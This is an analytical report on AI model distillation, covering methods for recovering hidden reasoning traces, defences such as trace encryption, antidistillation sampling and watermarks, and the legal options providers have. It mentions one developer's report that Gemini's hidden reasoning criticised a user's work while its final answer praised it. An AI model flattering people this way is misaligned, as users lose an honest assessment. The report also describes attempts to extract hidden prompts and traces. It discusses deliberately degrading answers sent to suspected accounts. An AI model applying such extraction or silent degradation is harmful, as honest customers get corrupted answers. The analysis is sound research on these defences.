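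Such help probably doesn't expose Anthropic's own recipe. Claude learned about AI research mainly from its training text, and Anthropic has little reason to include confidential notes in that text. But Claude could help Alibaba find a good recipe sooner. In the long run that may matter more than distillation, because Alibaba could reuse the recipe on its next model, while copied behaviour comes from one particular version of Claude. The leaders get this kind of help too, and with more compute they can run more copies of their best models, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI therefore thinks AI research assistance could widen the gap.

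### How methods spread in other ways

The table compares what a follower can get from outputs with what it can get from other sources.

| Source | Parameters | Recipe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs bought through an API | Almost none | Clues | Much of it, in the areas the follower asks about |
| An open-weight model | All | The architecture, but little about the training | All |
| A detailed research paper | None | Often a great deal | Only examples |
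| A researcher who changes employer | None, without theft | Possibly the most valuable parts | None |
| A rival's announcement | None | Evidence that a goal is reachable | Test scores and demonstrations |

Publication probably did more than distillation to spread the method for training reasoning models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in a Nature article, republished by Scientific American, that DeepSeek's R1 might have inspired almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models in some way. DeepSeek had also benefited from other people's openness. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had come up with new ideas and "built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

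Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a method from very little information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the broad outline of its design but built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard set of test proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute. The details that DeepMind hadn't yet published may account for much of the remaining difference in scores.

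Staff moves and gossip are harder to measure. A researcher who knows which of ten plausible ideas worked can spare a new employer nine failed experiments, and outputs seldom identify the right idea so directly. Stopping distillation would leave these routes open. Leaders also benefit from them, because they hire from smaller companies and universities and read their papers.

### The incentive to lead

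A company that expects others to copy its work quickly has less reason to pay for it. A simple model shows why the length of a lead matters. Let $C$ be the cost of developing an ability, $m$ the extra profit per month while no rival has it, and $L$ the lead in months. If the extra profit disappears when a rival catches up, the investment pays only if

$$mL > C$$

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing an ability that brings in an extra $200 million for each month of its lead. It needs a five-month lead to break even. With a seven-month lead it makes $400 million, but if copying cuts the lead to four months, it loses $200 million. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how helping followers catch up "a few months" sooner could change a leader's decision, even if distillation provides only a small share of the followers' total ability.

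Epoch AI connects this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that markets tend to underinvest in research because inventors can't capture all of its value. The problem applies to copied behaviour as well as copied methods, because a customer who wants a program fixed doesn't care whether the cheaper model's developer understands how the leader trained the original.

The best reply is that a leader whose outputs have been copied can still apply its method to a larger model or a new kind of task while the follower is collecting responses from the old model. Even a follower that learned the whole method on release day would need a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Copying therefore shortens each lead but doesn't stop the leader from gaining another, which may still be worth paying for.

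Leaders also gain from followers' research. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 and a design that makes models cheaper to run, and richer companies can use both on far more chips. But this benefit depends on followers continuing to publish, and Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024.

Investment hasn't collapsed so far. In April 2026, more than a year after OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying, Epoch AI described the American data-centre buildout as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. This is good evidence against the claim that copying makes leading pointless. Companies might have spent even more or chosen different research without copying, but nobody has measured this.

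Copying can weaken a follower's incentives too. Huang and colleagues worry that researchers who rely on distillation learn "what works" instead of "how it works", and that their employers neglect the computing infrastructure and basic research they would need to move ahead. They recommend combining distillation with that infrastructure and research work. DeepSeek may do both. It has developed methods that the rest of the field now uses and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, has also collected a rival's outputs on a large scale.

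## Hiding and altering reasoning traces

A company that sells access to a model can choose how much of the model's reasoning to show customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide the full reasoning text. Researchers have also proposed altering a model's outputs so that another model trained on them learns less, and the US government recommends something similar. Both approaches can make a model less useful to honest customers.

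### What the providers show

OpenAI hid the traces of its reasoning models from the start. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning.

Google and Anthropic showed full traces at first. Developers could read Gemini's traces in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, until Google replaced them with summaries in 2025. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said that very few people read the traces in the consumer app, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but began returning summaries with Claude 4. Its documentation at the time, *Extended thinking*, said that summaries kept the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse".

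| Provider | Earlier practice | What a customer can read now | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hidden since o1 | A summary, on request | Encrypted |
| Google | Visible in AI Studio until 2025 | A summary, on request | Encrypted |
| Anthropic | Visible until Claude 4 | A summary, which newer models omit unless the customer asks | Encrypted |

Anthropic's policy on showing reasoning has become stricter. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, customers get a summary of the reasoning by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. With newer models, they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original reasoning. Some newer models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. Preventing distillation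 isn't the only motive, since Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

A long task takes many requests, and a model works better if it can reread its earlier reasoning. The provider therefore gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the full trace. The software can't read this copy, but it stores it and sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it. Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean version of its documentation, says that every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, while the summary is optional.

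Followers have nonetheless sometimes recovered hidden traces, according to Anthropic's September report. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted what customers can do with the encrypted copies. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's notice to customers, explains that the API now checks whether a trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If a customer has edited any of them, the API returns an error, or drops the trace if the customer has chosen that option. This check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

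OpenAI has a similar rule. Its API drops earlier reasoning if a customer moves the conversation to another organization or to a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also drops earlier reasoning if the customer edits the earlier context. OpenAI describes this in its documentation as a safeguard against distillation.

### How much a summary gives away

Encryption protects only the trace, so the follower still has the question, the answer and perhaps the summary. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a separate model to write a plausible long trace from this material, then trained student models on the reconstructed traces.

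Their best-known result suggests that hiding reasoning traces gives providers limited protection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, which shows only summaries of its reasoning. The student scored 16.4% on MATH-500 after training on the answers and summaries, and 52.4% after training on reconstructed traces. But the model that reconstructed the traces had learned from another model's traces, so some of the improvement may have come from that other model rather than GPT-5.4 mini.

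The table shows how far this is true. Zhang and colleagues built one reconstructor from the traces of DeepSeek's R1 and another from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. JEEBench is a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. "Qwen" refers to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| What the student trained on | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
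|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Traces reconstructed with R1's help | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |
| Traces reconstructed with the small model's help | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
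| The small model's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |

Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training, so training made the student that scored 16.4% worse, probably by teaching it to write a vague summary instead of working through the problem. Reconstruction raised the score about 10 points above the untrained student's, not 36.

R1 could also have supplied that improvement by itself. Llama did better when trained directly on R1's traces, which anyone can generate from the published model. Reconstructed traces beat R1's own in only one of the four columns. This is unsurprising because R1 and GPT-5.4 mini score almost the same on MATH-500 (91.6% and 91.4%), so a follower that already has R1 has little to gain from the other model.

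The small model is a better test, because GPT-5.4 mini is far ahead of it on JEEBench (85.1% against 32.6%). GPT-5.4 mini's outputs did help here. In three columns, students trained on reconstructed traces scored 5 to 12 points higher than students trained on the small model's own traces, but only 0.2 to 3.3 points higher than before training. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm that the small model's traces would have caused.

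Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence of leakage when they used R1 as the teacher and treated its traces as hidden. With the small model's help and summaries of R1's reasoning, Qwen's score on JEEBench rose from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain it got from R1's real traces. Llama's score rose from 16.6% to 24.2%. Without the summaries, the gains almost disappeared, with Qwen reaching 29.7% and Llama slipping to 16.3%.

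So in this test the summaries revealed much more than the answers. They were detailed, with a median length of 537 tokens, because Zhang and colleagues had written them to resemble GPT-5.4 mini's, whose median is 592. A provider that returned only answers, or much shorter summaries, would presumably reveal less. Anthropic omits the summary by default, but a follower can still request it.

The experiment is small, and a company with more money could do better. Zhang and colleagues spent $173 to collect 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini. With R1's help, Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 responses to 80.8% with 15,000. The researchers expect reconstruction to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model the follower can use freely, as is the case with the newest Claude and GPT models. They didn't test such a teacher. Hiding traces therefore seems to reduce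 what a student learns from fine-tuning but not prevent it from learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference remains after reinforcement learning, as an earlier section described.

### Outputs that teach badly

Other defences leave the reasoning visible but make it worse training material. The best-known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and this defence makes it favour those that would most harm a student model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a follower will use, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in called a proxy student.

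A single setting controls the defence's strength. At zero, the teacher writes normally, and at higher values both student and teacher get worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts a teacher as usable if it still solves at least 70% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Within that range, the defence cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. The same seven-billion-parameter teacher solved 87% of the problems without a defence in Allouah and colleagues' tests, so at the 70% limit an honest customer would get a wrong answer to 30% of them instead of 13%.

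Allouah and colleagues describe the conflict between provider and follower as a game. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the provider's original model and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ the altered version that it releases. The follower doesn't have to train equally on everything it collects, so let $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ be the mixture of outputs it actually learns from after giving some of them more weight. The value $v(x,y)$ measures how much a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ would help the student. The provider then solves

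$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. In words, the provider releases the version of its model that gives the student the least, assuming that the follower will make the best possible use of it.

Two limits keep the game realistic:

$$D(\pi_{\text{rel}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad D(\pi_{\text{eff}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

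$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The released model can't differ too much from the original, or customers would stop paying for it. The follower also has to stay fairly close to what it collected, because it can reweight or discard responses but can't invent new ones.

Each side's best response to a fixed opponent has a simple form:

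$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

The follower puts more weight on valuable responses, and the provider makes them rarer. The numbers $\eta$ and $\lambda$ grow as the limits $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ loosen.

Suppose the original model answers a question with clear working (value 1) half the time and with unhelpful working (value 0) the other half. With $\lambda = 1$, the provider reduces the share of clear answers from 50% to 27%. A follower that reweights with $\eta = 1$ brings it back to 50%. More generally, substituting the provider's formula into the follower's gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$, so the follower cancels the defence when $\eta = \lambda$. In practice the cancellation is imperfect, because the follower has to estimate the values and has only a limited number of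 good responses to emphasize.

A follower can still recover a lot from altered traces. Allouah and colleagues estimated a response's value by checking whether a small training step on it would improve the student model on separate test problems. One low-value trace begins by discussing a spaceship's speed and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. Under the leading defences, students trained with less weight on such traces were roughly 50% more accurate than students trained on all traces equally (a relative increase, such as from 20% to 30%). Allouah and colleagues call this a lower bound on the leakage, because reweighting is about the simplest thing a follower could do.

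They also propose a cheaper defence, the product of experts. It treats a response as valuable if the teacher thinks it much more likely than a proxy student does, since such a response probably contains something the student hasn't learned. If $v$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, the provider's best response becomes

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\lambda}$$

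which multiplies the two models' probabilities together. If the teacher gives the best next token a probability of 90% and the proxy gives it 50%, with one alternative and $\lambda = 0.5$, the released model picks the best token 75% of the time.

The product of experts needs only the two models' ordinary predictions, while antidistillation sampling also has to estimate how each token affects a student's training. On GSM8K, the product of experts raised the cost of running the teacher to about 1.6 times normal, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative, and an AI judge preferred its traces. When students trained on everything equally, it looked clearly weaker than the expensive defences, but the difference narrowed once students reweighted their data. A 60% increase in running costs would still be enormous if applied to every request, so a provider would probably use the method only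 on suspicious accounts.

### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon and colleagues argue in their June 2026 paper that a defence can be judged only after specifying what the follower can do. They specify three things. The query budget is the total number of requests the follower can make. The data budget is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile describes what the API accepts and returns, such as whether a customer can write the opening words of the model's response, or see token probabilities as well as text. They set no limit on what the follower does on its own computers, because the provider can't restrict it.

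Query and data budgets are separate because good prompts are harder to get than extra responses. A follower with 5,000 problems and 20,000 requests can submit each problem four times, or repeatedly resubmit the ones the teacher got wrong. Earlier tests mostly assumed a follower would submit each problem once and train on whatever came back.

Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 problems. The method's outputs often contain obvious repetition, and deleting the repeated passages raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure, with no additional requests. Results from an older model may also not apply to a newer one, because the interface changes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, don't let customers write the start of a response,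 which earlier Anthropic models allowed.

The follower in these tests is also much weaker than the companies in the dispute. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, nearly 29,000 times the 5,231 in these tests. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a follower can ignore altered reasoning and reconstruct traces from the answers, though the results above suggest that this works much less well without an accurate summary.

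Libon and colleagues worry that a defence that scores well in tests could be worse than none if courts, regulators or the provider itself rely on it and neglect better protection. Some altered outputs are already in use. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which they cite, showed that the API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some requests. This was presumably meant to contaminate any records a follower collected, but nobody has published a test of how well it worked.

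### Watermarks

A watermark may reveal that someone has trained on a model's outputs, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the text uses the favoured half. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

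The provider could detect even a faint preference for the favoured half of tokens. An ordinary model's tokens would fall in that half 50% of the time. Suppose a student's do so 51% of the time in a sample of 100,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, chance alone would produce a result that high less than once in a billion samples. The provider would need a large amount of the student's output, which it could generate from a published model or buy through an API, but not the student's training data.

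A watermark of this kind would have narrowed the argument about R1 without settling it. It could show that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's text, but DeepSeek already admits that such text reached its models through the web. To show where the text came from, a provider would need a fingerprint, which uses a different key for each customer or group of accounts. If a student model had the preference tied to a suspected group's key, the open web would be a much less likely source. If the text had passed through a reseller, though, the fingerprint would identify the reseller's accounts, not the company that trained on the text.

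A follower can also weaken a watermark by having another model rewrite the text. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether watermarks survive reconstruction and the fine-tuning that follows. Watermarking would also fail to detect a follower that takes only grades from the teacher.

### What honest customers lose

The most direct loss is the ability to check a model's reasoning. When Google removed Gemini's traces from AI Studio, developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. One explained that the traces had shown where Gemini misunderstood a request, so the user could correct it, whereas with only summaries the user had to guess. The developer added that the traces had also contained criticism of the user's own work, which the final answer left out while praising the work.

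Google largely accepted the complaint. In *Massive Regression*, its staff conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. A Google employee suggested in the same thread that raw reasoning might one day be "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models do more and more of their work in it. A trace may not accurately record how a model reached its answer, but a summary written by another model is one step further removed, and the customer can't check it against the trace. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for every token of the hidden reasoning.

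The limits on editing earlier context affect a different group, developers whose software manages long conversations. Their programs may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic calls these uses legitimate and has built alternatives for them. A developer who hasn't switched to those alternatives can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but the model then works without it and may write many more tokens, for which the developer pays. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation also advises developers who delete a password or personal data from a conversation to delete all the reasoning that came after it. These burdens are real, but developers can see them and plan for them.

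Altered answers would be worse, because the customer wouldn't know about them. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that followers gain less from it. This is safe only if the companies suspect the right people. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. It would flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers, so roughly 85% of the accounts that got altered responses would belong to honest customers. These figures are invented, but any detector has this problem when distillers are rare.

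An account correctly identified as distilling can also carry requests from honest users. Proxy services mix distillation with requests from students and programmers, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' questions to Claude. These people may be breaking Anthropic's rules, or may not know they are using Claude. Either way, a subtle error in their code or medical information could hurt them, whereas if they were blocked they would at least know to look elsewhere.

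A provider does little harm by removing detail from an explanation, but more by changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Wrong answers are also a poor defence on the tasks followers care about most, because followers can filter out wrong programs and calculations. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies test for degraded responses. False answers would get through mainly on questions that are hard to check, where honest customers are also least likely to notice the mistake.

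## Terms of service, ownership of outputs and fairness

Providers also rely on contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google word their bans on training competing models differently, in ways that could matter in court.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Two exceptions let customers train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, if they don't distribute or sell it, and fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals using ChatGPT, contain the ban without the exceptions and also forbid extracting outputs automatically.

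Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", and list no exceptions.

None of these documents defines "compete". The providers' models write code, summarize documents and answer questions on almost any subject, so a provider could argue that nearly any general-purpose language model competes with its own. The bans also differ in that OpenAI restricts what a customer does with the text, while Anthropic restricts the purpose for which a customer uses Claude. A company that collected Claude's answers for ordinary work and later decided to train on them could argue that it had never used Claude to build a competitor.

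All three providers nonetheless leave ownership of outputs to the customer. OpenAI assigns any rights it has in an output to the customer. Anthropic does too, provided the customer complies with its terms, and Google disclaims ownership. The customer therefore owns the output but may not use it to train a competing model. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, offers a reason for wanting this arrangement: lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that accumulates through training and feedback.

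### Whom the terms bind

The account holder accepts the terms and is responsible for everything that happens through the account. Signing up under a false name doesn't change that, but the provider has to identify the account holder. If an employee opened the account, the provider must also show that the employee was acting for the company. Anthropic's terms bar anyone from accepting them for an organization without the authority to bind it, and a company could claim that a junior researcher had no such authority. That defence would be weak if the company knowingly used the data.

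Resellers usually breach the provider's terms. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or trade API keys. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval and forbids helping anyone else to train a competing model. But a company that buys from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider could still sue the company for inducing the reseller to break its contract, if it could prove that the company knew about the contract and intended the breach.

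Someone who finds a model's outputs online hasn't agreed to the developer's terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that the terms don't "run with" the text, so a competitor can train on answers that a user has posted. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI’s Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, makes the same argument about datasets. Because users own their outputs, they can publish them under an open licence, and OpenAI's restriction doesn't bind others who use the data. If DeepSeek's base model picked up OpenAI's answers only from public web pages, as DeepSeek says, training on them broke no contract with OpenAI.

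### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a provider must prove that the company accepted the terms and broke them, that the provider met its own obligations, and that the breach caused a loss. Anthropic's task is slightly easier than OpenAI's because its terms forbid even attempting to use Claude to train a competing model. It could therefore rely on evidence of the company's purpose without proving which responses went into the finished model.

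The main obstacle to enforcing these terms is copyright preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright claims. The lyrics website Genius didn't own the lyrics it displayed, but its terms forbade visitors to copy them for commercial use, and it sued Google for allegedly doing so. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that had scraped public posts, partly for similar reasons.

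An AI provider is in much the same position as Genius, because it wants to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Some courts would still enforce the customer's promise, so the outcome depends partly on where the provider sues. A provider could also argue that text with no human author falls outside copyright law, so that law can't override a contract about it.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because antitrust law and other public-policy rules can also defeat them. Newman and Sawicki (2026) want stronger rules against doubtful terms. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, they discuss voiding such terms and penalizing companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

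Even a successful claim might bring in little money. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits, and damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a follower paid $2 million for responses that saved it $50 million in research, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million for the breach. OpenAI's business agreement gives it more protection. It allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, and it removes the cap on damages for wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation.

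Both companies send claims for damages to private arbitration but can ask a court for an injunction. A court could order a follower to stop using Claude and perhaps to delete the responses it had collected, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Copyright in machine-written text

A copyright claim requires a valid copyright and copying of the protected expression. If a provider could bring one, it would be powerful, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work without proof of loss.

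The provider almost certainly has no copyright in its model's answers, because American law requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, which Henderson and Lemley discuss, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model generates the rhymes and the words, so nobody holds copyright in the poem. A person who substantially edits or arranges the text may own those contributions, but that person is the user, not the provider. In any case, the provider has usually assigned any rights it had to the user.

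Chinese law may protect AI outputs more readily, but that doesn't obviously help the provider. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture and held that it belonged to the person who wrote the prompts.

Encrypting reasoning traces doesn't solve the problem either. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, but a hidden trace is also machine-written, so it may not be copyrighted. A follower that tricks an API into revealing the trace may therefore not violate the act. Henderson and Lemley expect the act to give model developers little help.

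### Trade secrets

Federal trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The provider must identify the secret and prove that the follower obtained it by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation. The statute expressly allows reverse engineering, such as buying a product and working out how it functions.

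Ordinary answers are hard for a provider to claim as trade secrets, because it sells them to anyone who registers. OpenAI and Anthropic make the claim even harder by defining business customers' outputs in their contracts as the customer's confidential information.

Hidden reasoning traces are a much better candidate for trade secret protection than the outputs users see. Providers encrypt them, and a follower that opened accounts under false names to extract them would have used misrepresentation. The provider would still have to show that the follower obtained real traces, not explanations the model made up on request.

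A provider might also claim that collecting answers on a large scale is improper even when each answer is available. In 2020, a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in a case brought by Compulife, an insurance-software company. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but the court held that taking millions of them with a bot might still be improper. The analogy is imperfect because those quotes came from an existing secret database, whereas Claude writes each answer when a customer asks.

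Trade-secret law offers the provider better remedies than Anthropic's contract does. A court can order the follower to stop using the secret and to pay the provider for its losses or hand over what the follower gained. If the follower acted wilfully, the court can award up to twice that amount on top.

In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, partly on this basis. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a doctor to get access to its system and tried to trick it into revealing hidden instructions. The dispute concerned those instructions, not training on the system's answers.

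### Fraud and unauthorized access

To prove fraud, the provider must show that the follower knowingly lied, that the provider granted access because of the lie, and that it suffered a loss. False names, false locations and shell companies could all qualify as lies. Linking them to a particular company is harder, and so is proving a loss, since the follower may have paid for every response. The loss would be clearer if the follower had used stolen card details and the real cardholders got their money back.

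Fraud is worth pleading because California law, which governs most of these contracts, doesn't let a contract limit a party's liability for its own fraud. A provider that proved fraud could therefore recover more than the fees and might also win punitive damages.

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who use a computer without authorization or enter parts of it that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a system don't violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on the responses may therefore break the contract without violating the Act. A company suing under the Act must also usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

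A provider's claim of unauthorized access is stronger once it has banned the company. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Alibaba's alleged move to a second pool of Claude accounts after Anthropic banned the first resembles that case. But the provider can mainly recover the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage, not the value of what the student model learned. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the law will help model developers much.

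### The missing test case

Providers have mostly enforced their terms by suspending accounts or threatening to. For example, OpenAI warned users in September 2024 that it might ban them for trying to make o1 reveal its reasoning. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had tried to enforce such terms through damages or an injunction. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the companies when it accused them in February 2026. The Fudan University memo found that, as of that May, there was no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. A Reuters article carried by AsiaOne still described distillation as "not illegal" in November.

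The providers have good reasons to hesitate before suing. If a provider lost, every competitor would learn that the clause was unenforceable. A defendant could also demand records of how the provider had trained its own models. Suspending an account is also much quicker than suing.

Smaller developers have benefited from this restraint. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and builders of open models used to worry a great deal about the ban on competing models. The worry faded later in 2024, and he knows of no action against any smaller model builder. Under their terms, OpenAI and Anthropic don't waive their rights by failing to enforce them. But ignoring open breaches of a clause for years makes it harder to present that clause as a basic industry rule.

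### Suing a company in China

A provider that sued a Chinese company would first have to deliver the court papers through official channels, which can take many months. It would then need the company's training records, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without government approval. Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, and an American injunction would have little effect on engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou.

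Arbitration awards are easier to enforce because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty that generally requires national courts to recognize them. But Anthropic would use arbitration to seek damages, which its terms limit to the fees paid, so the remedy it could most easily enforce in China is also the least valuable.

A company with business in the United States is more exposed. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services to American customers, so a court could enforce a judgment against it there. American trade-secret law can also apply to conduct abroad. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Motorola recover damages for sales outside the United States by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. However, that case involved source code that former Motorola engineers had taken to Hytera, and source code is much more clearly a secret than answers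 Anthropic sells.

Chinese regulators might also act. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. If the law doesn't treat machine-written text as anyone's intellectual property, any such action would cover little of the alleged conduct.

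### The charge of double standards

Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies trained their models on content they had scraped from others and now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

Anthropic's dispute with book authors is the most useful comparison. According to Fudan University, a California court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let claims over pirated copies go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that Anthropic had downloaded about seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled for around $3,000 a book, covering roughly 500,000 works, according to Lichtenberg.

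The court judged Anthropic's use of the books separately from how it got them. Anthropic now makes the same distinction when it calls distillation legitimate but objects to fraudulent accounts. By that standard, the Chinese companies' alleged methods and the downloading of pirated books are both wrong, but Anthropic has no basis for calling the training itself theft.

The authors had the stronger legal claim because they own the copyright in their books, while Anthropic probably has none in Claude's answers. But a model distilled from Claude competes directly for Claude's customers, whereas a chatbot seldom replaces a particular novel. News publishers can make a better case that chatbots replace them. Anthropic's complaint about competition is commercially serious, but copyright law wasn't written to address it.

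Reddit sued Anthropic over scraping in 2025, relying on its user agreement instead of copyright. If Anthropic wins by arguing that copyright law preempts such an agreement, other companies can use the same argument against Anthropic's own terms.

Critics also point out that Western developers train on each other's outputs. The evidence for the best-known cases varies in quality.

| Student | Teacher | Evidence | Permission |
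|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Alpaca (2023) | An OpenAI model | Its developers published the method | None; they limited it to research, partly because of OpenAI's terms |
| GPT4All (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Its developers called it large-scale distillation | None known |
| Google's Bard (2023) | ChatGPT | A news report, which Google denied | None known |
| xAI's models | OpenAI's models | Musk's answer of "Partly" in court | None known |
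| Nvidia's Nemotron | Chinese open-weight models | Lambert's description | Depends on each model's licence |

The claim about Bard is the weakest. Henderson and Lemley cite a report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but note that he soon returned. Musk's admission is the strongest evidence, because it concerns a direct and well-funded competitor of OpenAI.

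Some developers of open-weight models allow distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and asked instead that the resulting models carry the name Llama. China's Commerce Ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but the statement reported by Chen and Li names no cases. The ministry may well be right, but a company that follows DeepSeek's licence isn't doing what Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing.

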